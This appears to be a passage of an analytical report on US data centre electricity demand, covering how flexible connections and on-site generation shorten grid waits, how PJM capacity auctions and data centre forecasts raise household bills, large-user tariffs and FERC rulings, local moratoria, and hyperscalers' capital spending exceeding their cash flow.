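| Share of annual energy the new users give up | Room for new demand (GW) | Hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 |
| 1% | 126 | 366 |

In the 0.25% case, the cuts are spread over 85 hours a year and last 1.7 hours on average. Most are partial, and in 88% of the hours with a cut, the new users keep at least half their power. The newsletter Hyperdimensional summarised this case as about 22 hours a year, which would be right if the data centres shut down completely each time.

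The 76 GW of room is unevenly spread. PJM has about 13 GW and Texas 6.5 GW, both less than half the growth in peak demand that utilities expect there by 2030. Other new customers would also take some of this room.

The study also leaves out the transmission network. A grid may have enough power plants for a new data centre but no line that can carry the electricity to it. Norris and colleagues say their figures do not show how much demand the system can accept. Their estimate is cautious in one respect, though, because it does not count the reserve plants that planners keep beyond the highest demand they have ever seen.

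Johnson and colleagues tested the idea with a more detailed model, in which power plants, batteries and lines between regions respond hour by hour. They kept the power plants and batteries at 2024 levels and placed the new demand where it would cause the fewest cuts.

| New demand (GW) | Energy given up | Hours a year with some cut, average | Regions that must cut over 90% in at least one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
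| 25 | under 0.1% | 2 | 7 of 16 |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 16 | 14 of 16 |
| 75 | 0.2% | 62 | 14 of 16 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 146 | 15 of 16 |
| 150 | 1.5% | 459 | 15 of 16 |

The energy figures are close to the Duke University results, but the requirement in the last column is much harder to meet. At 50 GW, data centres in most regions would have to disconnect almost entirely in their worst hour or replace the lost power with their own generators. When existing customers alone reach the ceiling, there is no room for new ones. Norris and colleagues set the ceiling at the highest peak in nine years, which demand does not reach in most years. Johnson and colleagues used 2024 and assumed that no region had spare reserves that year, so the peak hour never has room for data centres unless batteries can help.

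That assumption probably makes the grid look tighter than it is. The model also leaves out lines within each region and tests only one year of weather, which has the opposite effect. The researchers describe their results as upper limits.

Location makes the problem worse. If data centres are built at their announced sites, those in the South Atlantic would have to give up about 2% of their annual energy, compared with 0.2% in Texas. The South Atlantic cuts would fall in more than 550 hours a year.

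### What flexible data centres can already do

Engineers have shown that AI data centres can reduce their power use on request by pausing training jobs, slowing the chips down or sending work to another site. Johnson and colleagues report that operators of one working AI data centre cut its power use by 25% for three hours. *Shift or curtail?* (Khanal, Roh and colleagues, 2026) reviews field experiments in which data centres cut power by 10–40% for several hours and responded to emergency requests within tens of seconds, while protecting the most urgent jobs. In another trial, operators moved some live customer requests from Virginia to Illinois during a winter peak, and users noticed almost no extra delay.

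Cuts of this size would cover some of the need. In the 50 GW case, the average region has 16 hours a year with some cut, and nine of them require a cut of 25% or less. For the seven that require larger cuts, the builder can use on-site generators or batteries, which also let the chips keep working. *Job-Level Workload Allocation for Data Centers Under Flexible Interconnections* (2026) describes a control system that sets a power limit for each computing job and decides how much power to draw from on-site equipment.

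Johnson and colleagues point out that equipment bought for this purpose would run only a few hours a year, making its electricity very expensive, and would come from the same overstretched manufacturers. But data centres have traditionally kept diesel generators for emergencies, so some of the equipment may already be there. Air pollution rules often limit how long these generators can run.

The lost computing time costs a data centre little compared with a delay. A one-gigawatt site earning $11 billion a year would lose about $27 million, roughly a day's income, by giving up 0.25% of its annual output. The 2% cuts in the South Atlantic would cost it about a week's income a year. Owners have more reason to worry about contracts that promise customers uninterrupted service, and about a grid operator asking them to cut power use more often than expected.

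Grid operators are starting to write rules for such arrangements. In June 2026 FERC ordered all six regional operators under its authority to justify or reform their terms for large users and to develop services for flexible ones. Texas now requires large users to install equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them, and to cut their use during emergencies. In September Google, Nvidia, the software company Emerald AI and others formed an alliance to promote faster connections for flexible data centres. The alliance claims the existing grid could take about 100 GW of them, roughly double what Johnson and colleagues think is possible within practical limits.

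### How much of the wait can builders avoid?

A well-funded company can save several years by buying its own generators. If a site in Northern Virginia would wait seven years for a grid connection, generators that arrive in two years save it five, but they save only one year where the connection would take three. xAI moved faster in 2024, but few other builders were competing for the same equipment then.

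For the industry as a whole, on-site power has made less difference so far. The 4.9 GW running in October 2026 is less than a quarter of the data centre demand that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add this year. They think on-site plants will power well over half of new American data centres from 2028. If developers build only 30% of the 115 GW they have announced, the resulting capacity of about 35 GW would cover less than two years of growth at the 2026 rate. The forecast therefore depends on many more projects or a much higher completion rate.

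Flexible connections could matter more, because they make use of power plants that already exist. Half of the Duke University estimate would be 38 GW. But the trials measured how far a data centre could reduce its power use, not how much sooner it could connect. Even a fully flexible site needs a substation and transformers, which may take two to five years to arrive, and perhaps a new local line. A reasonable guess is that builders who order equipment early and accept reduced power at times of peak demand can shorten a wait of five to seven years to two or three. Companies that start later, or have less money, may have to wait for generators instead of a grid connection.

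## Do data centres raise other customers' electricity bills?

Data centres have raised bills in the PJM region, where spare capacity ran out as demand grew rapidly. In several other parts of the United States, new demand has had little effect on rates or has lowered them. The effect depends mainly on how much spare capacity a region has and how its regulators divide the costs.

### Capacity, energy and wires

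Extra demand can raise other customers' bills in three ways. It can raise capacity payments, which power plants receive for being available when demand peaks and which are priced by auction in PJM. It can raise wholesale energy prices, because the grid operator runs the cheapest plants first and turns to more expensive ones as demand grows, and the most expensive plant it needs in a given hour normally sets the price for all of them. Utilities also build lines and substations for new users, and often recover the cost from all their customers.

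Suppose existing customers use 100 GW for an hour, and the most expensive plant needed to supply them charges $40 per megawatt-hour (MWh). New data centres add 2 GW of demand, so the operator has to run another plant that charges $50. The existing customers now pay $10 more for each of their 100,000 MWh, or $1 million more for that hour, and the extra money goes to plants that would have run anyway.

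Only part of a rise in wholesale prices reaches households. Boston 25 News reports that wholesale power typically makes up about half of the retail price. Much of the rest pays for local wires and other costs that don't depend on what power plants charge. If wholesale prices rise by 10%, a $150 monthly bill rises by about $7.50, or 5%. The increase can also be delayed, because some suppliers own power plants or buy power in advance at a fixed price.

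Wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per MWh in the first half of 2026, according to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that watches PJM's markets for unfair pricing. Energy accounted for $72.68 of the total, transmission for $19.88 and capacity for $19.61, up from $6.39 a year earlier.

### How PJM's capacity auction works

PJM normally holds its main auction about three years before the June-to-May year in which the plants must be available. Past delays shortened the gap to about 23 months for the July 2026 auction, which covered the year starting in June 2028.

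PJM first forecasts peak demand, then works out how much capacity it needs to keep shortages to about one day in ten years. For 2028/29, it needed 156,013 MW. Plant owners offer their dependable capacity, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted plant the same price.

That price is very sensitive to small changes in demand. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, describes the sliding scale PJM uses. The price is at its maximum when supply covers 99% of the requirement or less, falls to half the maximum at 101.5%, and reaches zero at 106%. With a requirement of 156,013 MW, the difference between the maximum price and half of it is about 3,900 MW of supply.

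Data centres affect the price before they open because PJM includes their expected demand in its forecast. Utilities tell PJM about the large customers they expect, and PJM checks their reports and adjusts its forecast. For the July 2026 auction, Monitoring Analytics counted 21,470 MW of data centre demand in the forecast, of which 16,436 MW, about three-quarters, was growth beyond the demand already built into PJM's figures.

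PJM's requirement rises by about 0.94 MW for every megawatt of forecast peak demand, so this growth added roughly 15,450 MW to it. Power plants fell 6,831 MW short of the requirement, but without this growth the same plants would have exceeded it by about 8,600 MW.

| Year of supply | Price, $ per MW per day | Set by the temporary cap? | PJM's estimate without the cap | Auction total, $ billion | Monitor's estimate of data centres' share, $ billion |
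|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | no | – | 2.2 | – |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | no | – | 14.7 | 9.3 |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | yes | 388.57 | 16.1 | 7.3 |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | yes | 529.80 | 16.4 | 6.5 |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | yes | 554.72 | 16.4 | 6.3 |

The prices and auction totals come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The total for 2028/29 is the price of $325 multiplied by 138,318 MW and 365 days. PJM introduced the cap with FERC's approval, after the price had risen ninefold in one auction. Its estimates of the results without the cap assume that plant owners would have made the same offers, which PJM cannot know. These estimates apply to most of the region, but in the Chicago area the 2028/29 price would have reached $776.69 without the cap.

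Even with a shortfall of 6,831 MW, PJM (2026) expects to have 14.7% more capacity than forecast peak demand in 2028/29. This is below its 20% target, and PJM describes the result as a greater level of risk. The auction for 2027/28 also fell short, by about 6,500 MW. High prices should attract new power plants, but the July auction brought in only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades to old ones. PJM is now planning a separate emergency purchase of new supply.

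These prices do little to discourage data centre builders. One gigawatt of capacity at $325 per megawatt-day costs about $119 million a year, or roughly 1% of what a site of that size might earn.

### How much of the cost comes from data centres?

Monitoring Analytics attributes $29.4 billion (46%) of the $63.6 billion in capacity costs over the last four auctions to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

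The monitor's estimate is the actual cost of each auction minus what the monitor calculates it would have cost without data centre demand. For 2026/27, Lahvis and colleagues report that the added demand raised payments to power plants by 82.1% but the amount of capacity purchased by only 0.7%. Almost all of the extra money therefore went to capacity that PJM would have had anyway.

Data centres' share of the auction total fell from 63% for 2025/26 to 38% for 2028/29, even though PJM's forecast included more of them each time. Much of the fall is due to the price cap, which limits how far any new demand can raise the price. Without the cap, data centres would have increased the 2027/28 payments by 283% instead of 65.5%.

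Customers as a group probably pay less than the auction totals suggest because, as PJM points out, suppliers do not pay the auction price for capacity from their own power plants or long-term contracts. The monitor's $29.4 billion is a share of the same totals, so it may also overstate the amount that reaches customers' bills.

A 46% share for data centres also doesn't mean that everything else caused the other 54%. More than 9 GW of power plants closed in PJM between 2023 and 2025, according to the newsletter writer Nathan Hammer. PJM also changed how it rates plants' reliability, which reduced the capacity that wind and solar farms could sell. New plants were slow to replace what the grid had lost. Lahvis and colleagues cite an average of 7.4 years between a gas plant's application and its connection agreement, and developers in PJM often blame permits and equipment for later delays.

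When supply is this tight, removing any one of these causes could have lowered the price a great deal. A similar calculation for the closed power plants might also produce a figure in the billions, and the shares calculated this way for each cause could add up to more than 100%. PJM's *2027/2028 Shortfall Paper* (2026) attributes that year's shortage to both the surge in data centres and supply-chain problems.

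There is still a good case that data centres are the main new cause. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for about 30 GW of that. The old power plants and slow queues would have mattered much less if demand had stayed flat.

### Paying for data centres that may never open

For 2027/28, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centres, of which about $6.2 billion was for forecast demand from sites that developers had not yet built, according to the trade news site Utility Dive. If some of those sites never open, customers will have paid high prices because of demand that did not exist.

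Hammer reports that the monitor told FERC in September 2026 that 4,017 MW of the forecast demand had been cancelled or delayed, 42% of the growth PJM had assumed. Utilities do not always overestimate demand, though. In the summer of 2025, large users needed 14% more power than forecast in the Chicago area and 12% more in Dominion's territory, which includes Northern Virginia. In three other areas, the expected demand did not appear at all.

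PJM is due to hold its next capacity auction from 9 to 15 December 2026, for the year starting in June 2029. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that the monitor and state consumer advocates want PJM to delay it. On 27 November, advocates from five states asked FERC to order a postponement. The monitor has warned that data centre forecasts could add $5–10 billion to the auction's cost, according to Michael Phillips, who writes a newsletter on Maryland politics.

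PJM's board refused to move the date. It argued that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable and that the cap, which FERC has extended to this auction, would keep costs from rising above their current level. But in July the board had itself told staff to exclude new large users, including data centres, from the calculation beyond those in the 2028/29 forecast. In October FERC rejected the package containing that rule but left PJM free to submit a new version.

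The cap prevents a high forecast from raising the price much above its present level. A lower forecast could reduce the price, so the dispute is mostly about whether customers get a year of lower prices.

### Energy prices and power lines

Energy prices accounted for 61% of the increase in PJM's wholesale costs from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, rising by $23.47 per MWh. Capacity accounted for 34%.

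Most of the rise in energy costs should not be blamed on data centres, because total demand in PJM rose by only 2.5%. Almost half of the rise in the average real-time price came from penalties that PJM's pricing system adds when power lines are overloaded, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge*. Another third came from fuel costs. A severe winter storm pushed up gas prices in January, when wholesale power cost $191 per MWh, roughly twice as much as in May.

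*Processing Power* (Reaser, Kay and Taylor, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, used a model to separate the effect of data centres from such events. The model simulates, hour by hour, which power plants would run in 23 regional markets, with limits on how much electricity the regions can trade. The paper estimated in July 2026 that data centres had already raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average nationwide.

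In the October revision, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) raised their estimate, putting the national increase at 6.9% by 2025 and the increase in northern Virginia at 15.0%. They expect the national increase to reach 12.3% by 2028. Trade between regions spreads the increase to places with few data centres, and about half of the extra money goes to plants that would have run anyway.

If half of a 6.9% wholesale increase reaches bills, retail prices rise by about 3.5%. A household that uses 1,000 kWh a month at the 2025 American residential average of 17.3 cents per kWh would pay about $6 more a month. The model simulates only the running of power plants, so higher capacity payments would add to this.

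The effect on overall inflation is small. Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026) estimate in *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* that data centres will add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to consumer price inflation in 2030.

Power lines have added less so far. Transmission costs in PJM rose by only 5.6% in the year to the first half of 2026, but the lines that planners have approved will take years to build and pay for. PJM moved ahead with about $22 billion of new transmission between 2024 and 2026, mainly because of data centres, according to Maryland's consumer advocate. Few of the data centres are in Maryland, but the advocate calculates that the state's customers will pay about $1.6 billion of the total over ten years, as Phillips reports in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*.

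### When new demand lowers rates

A grid costs nearly the same to run whether customers use it heavily or lightly. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its grid and sells 10 TWh, so each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents of grid costs. Data centres then buy another 2 TWh. If serving them adds $100 million a year, the cost per kilowatt-hour falls to about 9.2 cents for everyone. If it adds $300 million, the cost rises to about 10.8 cents. At $200 million, the cost stays at 10 cents because each new kilowatt-hour costs as much to serve as the old ones.

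North Dakota had spare generation when new demand arrived. Its electricity use grew by almost 40%, and its prices fell by about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour after inflation. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle documented the price drop but describe the overall relationship between demand growth and prices as mixed and uncertain.

Other studies of the past decade have also found small effects, in both directions. EPRI's *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill* (2026), which covers data centres built from 2015 to 2024, found that doubling data centre capacity lowered residential prices by 3.5%. Developers may choose places with cheap power, which would make data centres look as if they had lowered prices. To avoid this bias, the study predicted where data centres would go from a 1947 plan for the interstate highways, which today's electricity prices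 cannot have influenced.

The EPRI estimate holds total demand fixed, so it is hard to apply to a region where data centres are adding many gigawatts. Hammer cites an MIT working paper that found new data centres raised average residential prices by 2.1% between 2010 and 2024, and an Institute for Energy Research study that found no statistically significant relationship. The energy consultancy E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) notes that growing demand has tended to go with smaller rate increases, and that the Berkeley laboratory found the same pattern everywhere except PJM.

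The EPRI and MIT data end in 2024, before the first very high PJM auction price took effect in June 2025. They mostly describe a period when many grids had capacity to spare. They are a good guide to what happens when a data centre moves into a region with spare capacity, but not to PJM today.

High capacity prices need not last, either. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, had a record summer price of $666.50 per MW per day for 2025/26. In the next auction, owners offered 3.4% more capacity, much of it solar, and the average price over the year fell from $212–217 to $116–126. When a grid is close to its limit, prices are so sensitive that a few percent more supply can cut them this much. The relief may not last, since the body that oversees grid reliability still rates MISO's risk of a shortage within five years as high.

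Rates are therefore most likely to fall where power plants and lines have spare capacity and data centres pay their share of the fixed costs. They are most likely to rise where the grid is already short of capacity and most suppliers buy capacity at the auction price. A region can move from the first group to the second in a few years as data centres use up its spare capacity.

### What households have paid

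The effect of auction prices on bills is clearest in New Jersey. A typical monthly bill from the utility PSE&G rose by $26.87 in June 2025, and the state regulator called PJM's auction "the main driver". Suppliers there buy nearly all their capacity through the auctions, without long-term contracts to soften the increase.

The regulator did not say how much of the $26.87 was due to data centres. Monitoring Analytics estimates that data centres added $11.11 to the wholesale cost of each MWh in the first half of 2026 through capacity payments alone. A household that uses 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $11 more a month if its supplier passed on the full amount and charged every customer the same per kilowatt-hour.

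Most other household figures cover several causes or look years ahead. Except where stated, those below come from Hammer.

| Place and date | Change in monthly bill | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey (PSE&G), June 2025 | up $26.87 | Actual increase, mainly from the capacity auction |
| Virginia, 2026 | up $11.24 | Approved increase in basic rates, from all causes |
| Maryland, recent years | up $10–20 or more | Consumer advocate's estimate of added capacity charges (Phillips) |
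| Oregon (Portland General Electric), July 2026 | down $1.91 | New rates that charge data centres about 29% more |
| Virginia (Dominion), by 2040 | up $14–37 | State auditor's projection, in 2024 dollars, if data centre growth is unrestricted |
| Georgia, around 2029 | up $20 or down $15 | State regulator's staff (Boston 25 News) and Georgia Power disagree |

The Maryland figure comes from an official who is campaigning against the auctions, and he has not published the calculation. The Virginia increase for 2026 is more reliable, but regulators did not say how much of it, if any, came from data centres.

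In Georgia, the utility expects payments from data centres to lower a typical bill by at least $15 a month from 2029 to 2031. The regulator's staff warned that building power plants to serve the data centres could add about $20. The effect on bills will depend heavily on how many of the promised data centres open and how much power they buy.

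## Who pays for new power supply, and can regulators or residents block data centres?

Regulators who want to protect households from the cost of data centres can charge the largest users more, attach conditions to their grid connections, or refuse to connect them. Charges have to be very high to discourage anyone. For a one-gigawatt site that costs about $45 billion, an extra $100 million a year is equivalent to paying 0.2 percentage points more interest on the debt. Refusing a connection, or setting a condition that takes years to meet, can stop a project.

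FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves the rules of wholesale power markets and the price of using the transmission network. States decide how retail customers share the costs, and state and local governments decide where developers may build.

### PJM's emergency purchase

In January 2026 President Trump and a bipartisan group of governors proposed a one-time auction in PJM. Technology companies would bid on 15-year contracts, in effect paying for new power plants, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Biggest U.S. grid to launch emergency power auction for AI boom*. PJM's version, the reliability backstop procurement, is a last-resort purchase of supply that the normal capacity auctions failed to attract. PJM would charge the cost to the companies that sell electricity to retail customers.

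The planned purchase has shrunk over the year. In April PJM proposed to add about 14.9 GW for large users expected by the summer of 2029. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought a later redesign would cut that to roughly 9 GW, Utility Dive reported. PJM then set the target at 6.831 GW, the shortfall in its July auction.

PJM would pay each winning plant its own bid rather than one price for all. A bid could exceed $555 per MW per day as long as the average of accepted bids, weighted by megawatts, did not. For example, PJM could accept 3,000 MW at $700 and 4,000 MW at $400, which averages about $529. Contracts of up to 15 years would give a plant's lenders far more certainty than the one-year contracts of a normal auction. But the plants would not have to be running until June 2032, four years after the start of the shortage PJM is trying to fill.

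Buying the full amount at the maximum average price would cost about $1.38 billion a year, or $20.8 billion over 15 years, according to The Energy News Beat, an energy newsletter. The new plants' earnings in PJM's regular auctions would offset part of this. If the regular price stayed at $325, the extra cost would be about $570 million a year. A one-gigawatt data centre that paid $555 for all its capacity would spend about $200 million a year, less than 2% of what it might earn.

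On 29 September, the day before bidding was due to open, FERC accepted the price limit, the contract length and the bidding method, but suspended the plan until 28 February 2027. FERC's chair complained of a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

The main dispute was over who would pay. PJM wanted to charge each utility's area according to its near-term growth in demand from large users. FERC was concerned that PJM's measure could miss new data centres already included in the baseline forecast, according to The National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*. If an area had 500 MW of new data centres and the baseline already included 300 MW of them, PJM would count only 200 MW of growth, and customers in other areas would pay part of that area's share. FERC also questioned the $1.5 million per MW that suppliers would have to post as security, or about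 $10 billion for the full purchase.

The Department of Energy backed FERC in October, in what seems to be its first such filing in at least five years. The department argued that large users, not households or other businesses, must pay for the power plants and related infrastructure their projects need (Howland, 2026, *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*).

PJM (2026) filed an amended plan on 29 October. Each area's share would depend on how much large users' demand grows between the actual 2026 summer peak and the forecast for 2028/29, and utilities would have to report firm figures for that growth. PJM also reduced the security and removed an exemption for some municipal and cooperative utilities. If FERC agrees, bidding will open on 1 March 2027, and PJM will publish the results on 10 May.

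The amendment should shift more of the cost to the areas where data centres are growing, but not necessarily to the data centres themselves. If one area accounts for 60% of the growth, its suppliers pay 60% of the cost, and state regulators then influence how much of that households pay. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM acknowledged, when it filed the original plan, that the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers.

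Maryland's consumer advocate has estimated the possible cost if states did not. Under the original plan, two of the state's utility areas would have been responsible for 135.4 MW, at a cost of up to $562.8 million over 15 years, Phillips reports. If households bore all of it, the monthly charge would be $10.63 in one area and 39 cents in the other. But 135.4 MW at $555 per MW-day costs only about $411 million over 15 years, so the estimate must include something else. It also predates the new way of dividing costs.

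PJM will recalculate the amount before it buys. The total could be smaller because PJM will subtract supply that large users have arranged privately, and because utilities have been cutting their forecasts.

The consumer advocates have asked to delay PJM's regular December auction because of the same falling forecasts. They had also asked PJM's board for a separate auction for data centres. In their complaint to FERC, they seek a ruling by 8 December, the day before bidding opens, and warn that FERC might be unable to rerun the auction or order refunds afterwards. PJM's lawyers replied that such a "sweeping change" could not reasonably be settled in less than two weeks, Phillips reports. FERC allowed a delay of about six months in 2024, but PJM itself had requested it. The December auction is the last under the current price cap, so forecasting errors could cost customers much more from May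 2027.

### Special tariffs for large users

A utility tariff is a published set of prices and conditions that a regulator approves. Many utilities now have separate tariffs for very large customers. The Smart Electric Power Alliance, an industry group, and the university-based NC Clean Energy Technology Center maintain a database of these tariffs and related service rules. It listed 77 at the end of March 2026, of which regulators had approved 51 and 26 were still proposals, according to the centre's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*. Utility Dive reported that state regulators approved 29 in 2025, compared with 14 from 2018 to 2024.

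The best-documented case is in Ohio, where American Electric Power's local utility, AEP Ohio, ended its refusal of new data centre agreements in July 2025 with a tariff for new sites of 25 MW or more. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets out the main terms:

- A large site pays for at least 85% of the capacity it has contracted for, even if it uses less. A 500 MW site that draws only 200 MW pays for 425 MW.
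- The contract lasts up to 12 years, including up to four years in which demand builds up.
- A customer without strong credit ratings and large cash reserves must provide security equal to half of its minimum payments over the whole contract.
- A customer can leave early only after five years at full demand, and must then pay another three years of minimum charges.

The security requirement matters most to smaller developers. If a site's minimum payments were $50 million a year for 12 years, a developer would have to provide $300 million in security before it received any rent. A company with high enough credit ratings and more than $3 billion in cash would not have to provide any.

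AEP Ohio reported more than 30,000 MW of interest from data centres before the tariff. When it asked developers to pay for an engineering study, it received requests for 13,022.7 MW at 36 sites. After seeing the contracts, developers signed for 5,642 MW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks*.

More than half of the original demand disappeared when each developer had to show control of a site and pay a fee of at most $100,000. A developer with a serious multibillion-dollar project would not abandon it over that sum, though some may have left because they already knew what the contracts would require. The drop from 13,000 MW to 5,642 MW is harder to interpret because it could include serious projects whose developers found the terms too expensive or went to another utility.

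The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes the 30,000 MW starting point. It told The Marietta Times (*AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, 2026) that AEP Ohio had never used that figure as a planning forecast and had not changed what it told PJM about future demand. AEP Ohio told state regulators that it would use the smaller figure in PJM's transmission planning. The disagreement matters because a smaller queue does not affect the price of capacity if the demand forecast given to PJM stays the same.

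The tariff did not stop data centre growth in the area. AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12,219 MW before it took effect, and its contracted total is now 17,861 MW, well above the 8,000–10,500 MW peak demand of all its Ohio customers in recent years. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had opposed the settlement behind the tariff, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). The Counsel, a state advocate, thinks their alternative would have shifted more costs to households. Manufacturers are challenging the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court, partly because they object to a utility singling out one industry.

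Tariffs like this protect other customers from paying for lines that nobody uses. They offer less protection from the cost of lines and power plants that data centres do use, because regulators in many states have not yet decided how to divide those costs. Experts told Utility Dive that it was too soon to know whether the tariffs were working.

### Connection on condition

Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares the proposals that six grid operators made in November in response to FERC's June 2026 orders. The proposals differ a great deal by region, and FERC has not yet approved them.

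SPP, which runs the grid in the central plains, would limit how much its other customers contribute to the lines a new large user needs. The limit would be $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is lower, so any site above 50 MW could get at most $25 million. A one-gigawatt site that needed $200 million of upgrades would pay $175 million, about 0.4% of the cost of the site, over up to 40 years.

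PJM proposes to study power plants and large users together in a 12-month cycle and to connect some users sooner if they agree to cut their demand at certain times. Those users would have to respond within five minutes. PJM would suspend a customer for 120 days after a first failure and end the service after a second. It also wants to let customers subtract no more than 50 MW of on-site generation from their grid use, with some exemptions. Builders who plan to run large gas generators beside a grid connection could then face much higher grid charges.

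New England's operator goes further and would require large users that want uninterrupted service to bring new power supply with them. PJM had proposed something similar for its whole region in an August filing. In a shortage, utilities would have cut off new sites of 50 MW or more before other customers, unless the sites had secured their own supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. FERC accepted PJM's proposed register of large users but rejected the rest of the package in October. PJM would have had to rely on utilities and states to disconnect the sites anyway, because it has no authority to do so itself.

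Texas already has such a law, Senate Bill 6, which covers users of 75 MW or more and requires some of them to switch to backup generators or reduce demand in a grid emergency. The law does not seem to have deterred developers. The Texas branch of American Electric Power had 13 GW of large projects that complied with it in one autumn and 36 GW when Utility Dive reported on it later. The projects were backed by letters of agreement, which are weaker than supply contracts. A Texas state fund has also lent $4.1 billion at 3% interest for 5,446 MW of gas plants, which puts the risk on taxpayers instead of electricity customers.

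### Promises to pay

Some companies have promised to cover their costs. The White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge commits its signatories to protect consumers from price rises caused by large users. Seven utilities in PJM's region have signed, including Dominion and Exelon. The pledge is voluntary, so how well it protects households depends on whether regulators write the same promise into tariffs.

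A promise tied to a particular project is easier to check. SB Energy, which is developing a 10 GW data centre campus in Piketon, Ohio, has committed to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines, according to the utility AEP Ohio (2026). This is $420 million per gigawatt, or about 1% of the cost of the chips and buildings. The utility expects power to reach the site in 2029, if regulators approve the lines.

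Other contributions are much smaller. *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit* (Shillcock, 2026) reported that five data centre companies gave $8.4 million to help Ohio customers with their bills. A one-gigawatt site might earn that much in about seven hours. The article put the number of people the money could help at about 21,000, while AEP Ohio has 1.5 million customers.

### Local refusals and the case against them

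Residents have more influence over land use than over electricity prices. A local government can declare a moratorium, a temporary ban on new projects, and FERC's proposed connection rules would leave decisions about sites to the states. So a developer with a signed power contract can still lose its site.

Ohio state representative David Thomas said that more than one community in his district had adopted a moratorium, according to WVXU's *Ohio House bill would extend data center tariff to rest of state* (2026). Thomas thinks local bans are bad policy but wants to remove the reasons for them. He and a Democratic colleague have introduced a bill that would extend rules like AEP Ohio's to the whole state and forbid utilities from passing data centres' costs to other customers. Such a law would address complaints about electricity bills, but not about noise, water use or the loss of farmland.

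The main argument against refusing projects is the money they bring. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce estimated that ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centre materials would reduce investment by 35% and revenue by $500 million by 2030. The Chamber was defending the exemption, and its estimate concerns a tax rather than a ban. But taxes could influence a developer more than most of the charges described above. At a 6% sales tax, an exemption saves $600 million on every $10 billion of purchases, more than SB Energy's transmission lines will cost per gigawatt. A state that withdrew the exemption might well lose projects to its neighbours, with little effect on the number built nationally.

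The available figures on cancelled or delayed demand don't isolate the effect of local opposition:

| What changed | Size of the change | Who counted, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre demand at AEP Ohio | from over 30,000 MW to 5,642 MW | The utility compared early interest with new contracts |
| Exelon's "high-probability" data centre forecast | down 11,000 MW in summer 2026 | The utility revised its forecast; Maryland's advocate cites the cut |
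| Large-user forecasts in the FERC case on PJM's purchase | from 14.8 GW to 6.8 GW | An opponent of PJM's plan compared forecasts |
| Expected demand in PJM's auction forecast | 4,017 MW cancelled or delayed | The market monitor reported it to FERC |

These four figures all concern PJM's region and overlap, so they cannot be added together. Demand may drop out of a forecast because a town refused the project, or because the developer ran out of money or had asked several utilities for the same power. Some of the original entries were also weak. When Maryland's advocate examined the seven data centre projects in the relevant forecast, none had a formal agreement with a utility.

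### Stopped, moved or repriced?

So far these measures have mostly made projects more expensive and removed weak ones. The clearest outright stop was AEP Ohio's refusal to sign new agreements, which lasted more than two years, but developers signed for another 5,642 MW when it ended. Ohio, the state with the best-known strict tariff, also attracted the largest new contract. That contract, for a 10.4 GW SB Energy site, was the main reason American Electric Power's contracted demand from large users across all its states rose by 22% to 84 GW by October 2026, according to Howland (2026), in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*.

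There is less evidence that the rules have moved projects. Some developers who left AEP Ohio's queue may have built elsewhere, but nobody can tell from the utility's totals. The growth in Texas could be due to its faster connections as much as to developers avoiding rules in other states.

Requiring developers to bring new supply would limit them much more than any of the charges. A developer can easily afford $200 million a year for capacity, but it would have to wait until 2031 for a large gas turbine. If more regions adopt New England's approach, or FERC accepts a new version of PJM's plan, developers will have to compete for the same scarce turbines and generators before they can get uninterrupted service from the grid.

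## Why are the largest technology companies spending more cash than their businesses bring in?

The charges regulators have so far put on data centres are small compared with the price of the chips and buildings, which have used up the largest technology companies' spare cash. Their businesses bring in more money than ever, but capital spending has grown more than three times as fast, and in 2026 it exceeded the cash available to pay for it.

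Murugaboopathy (2026), a Reuters journalist, analysed the accounts of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle for the first nine months of 2026. Their combined operating cash flow rose 29% to a record $542.9 billion, while capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion. That left free cash flow of minus $14 billion, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier. Capital spending had not exceeded operating cash flow before in data going back to 2011.

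These figures imply that operating cash flow grew by about $122 billion and capital spending by about $280 billion. If spending had grown by only 29%, the surplus would have risen to about $185 billion.

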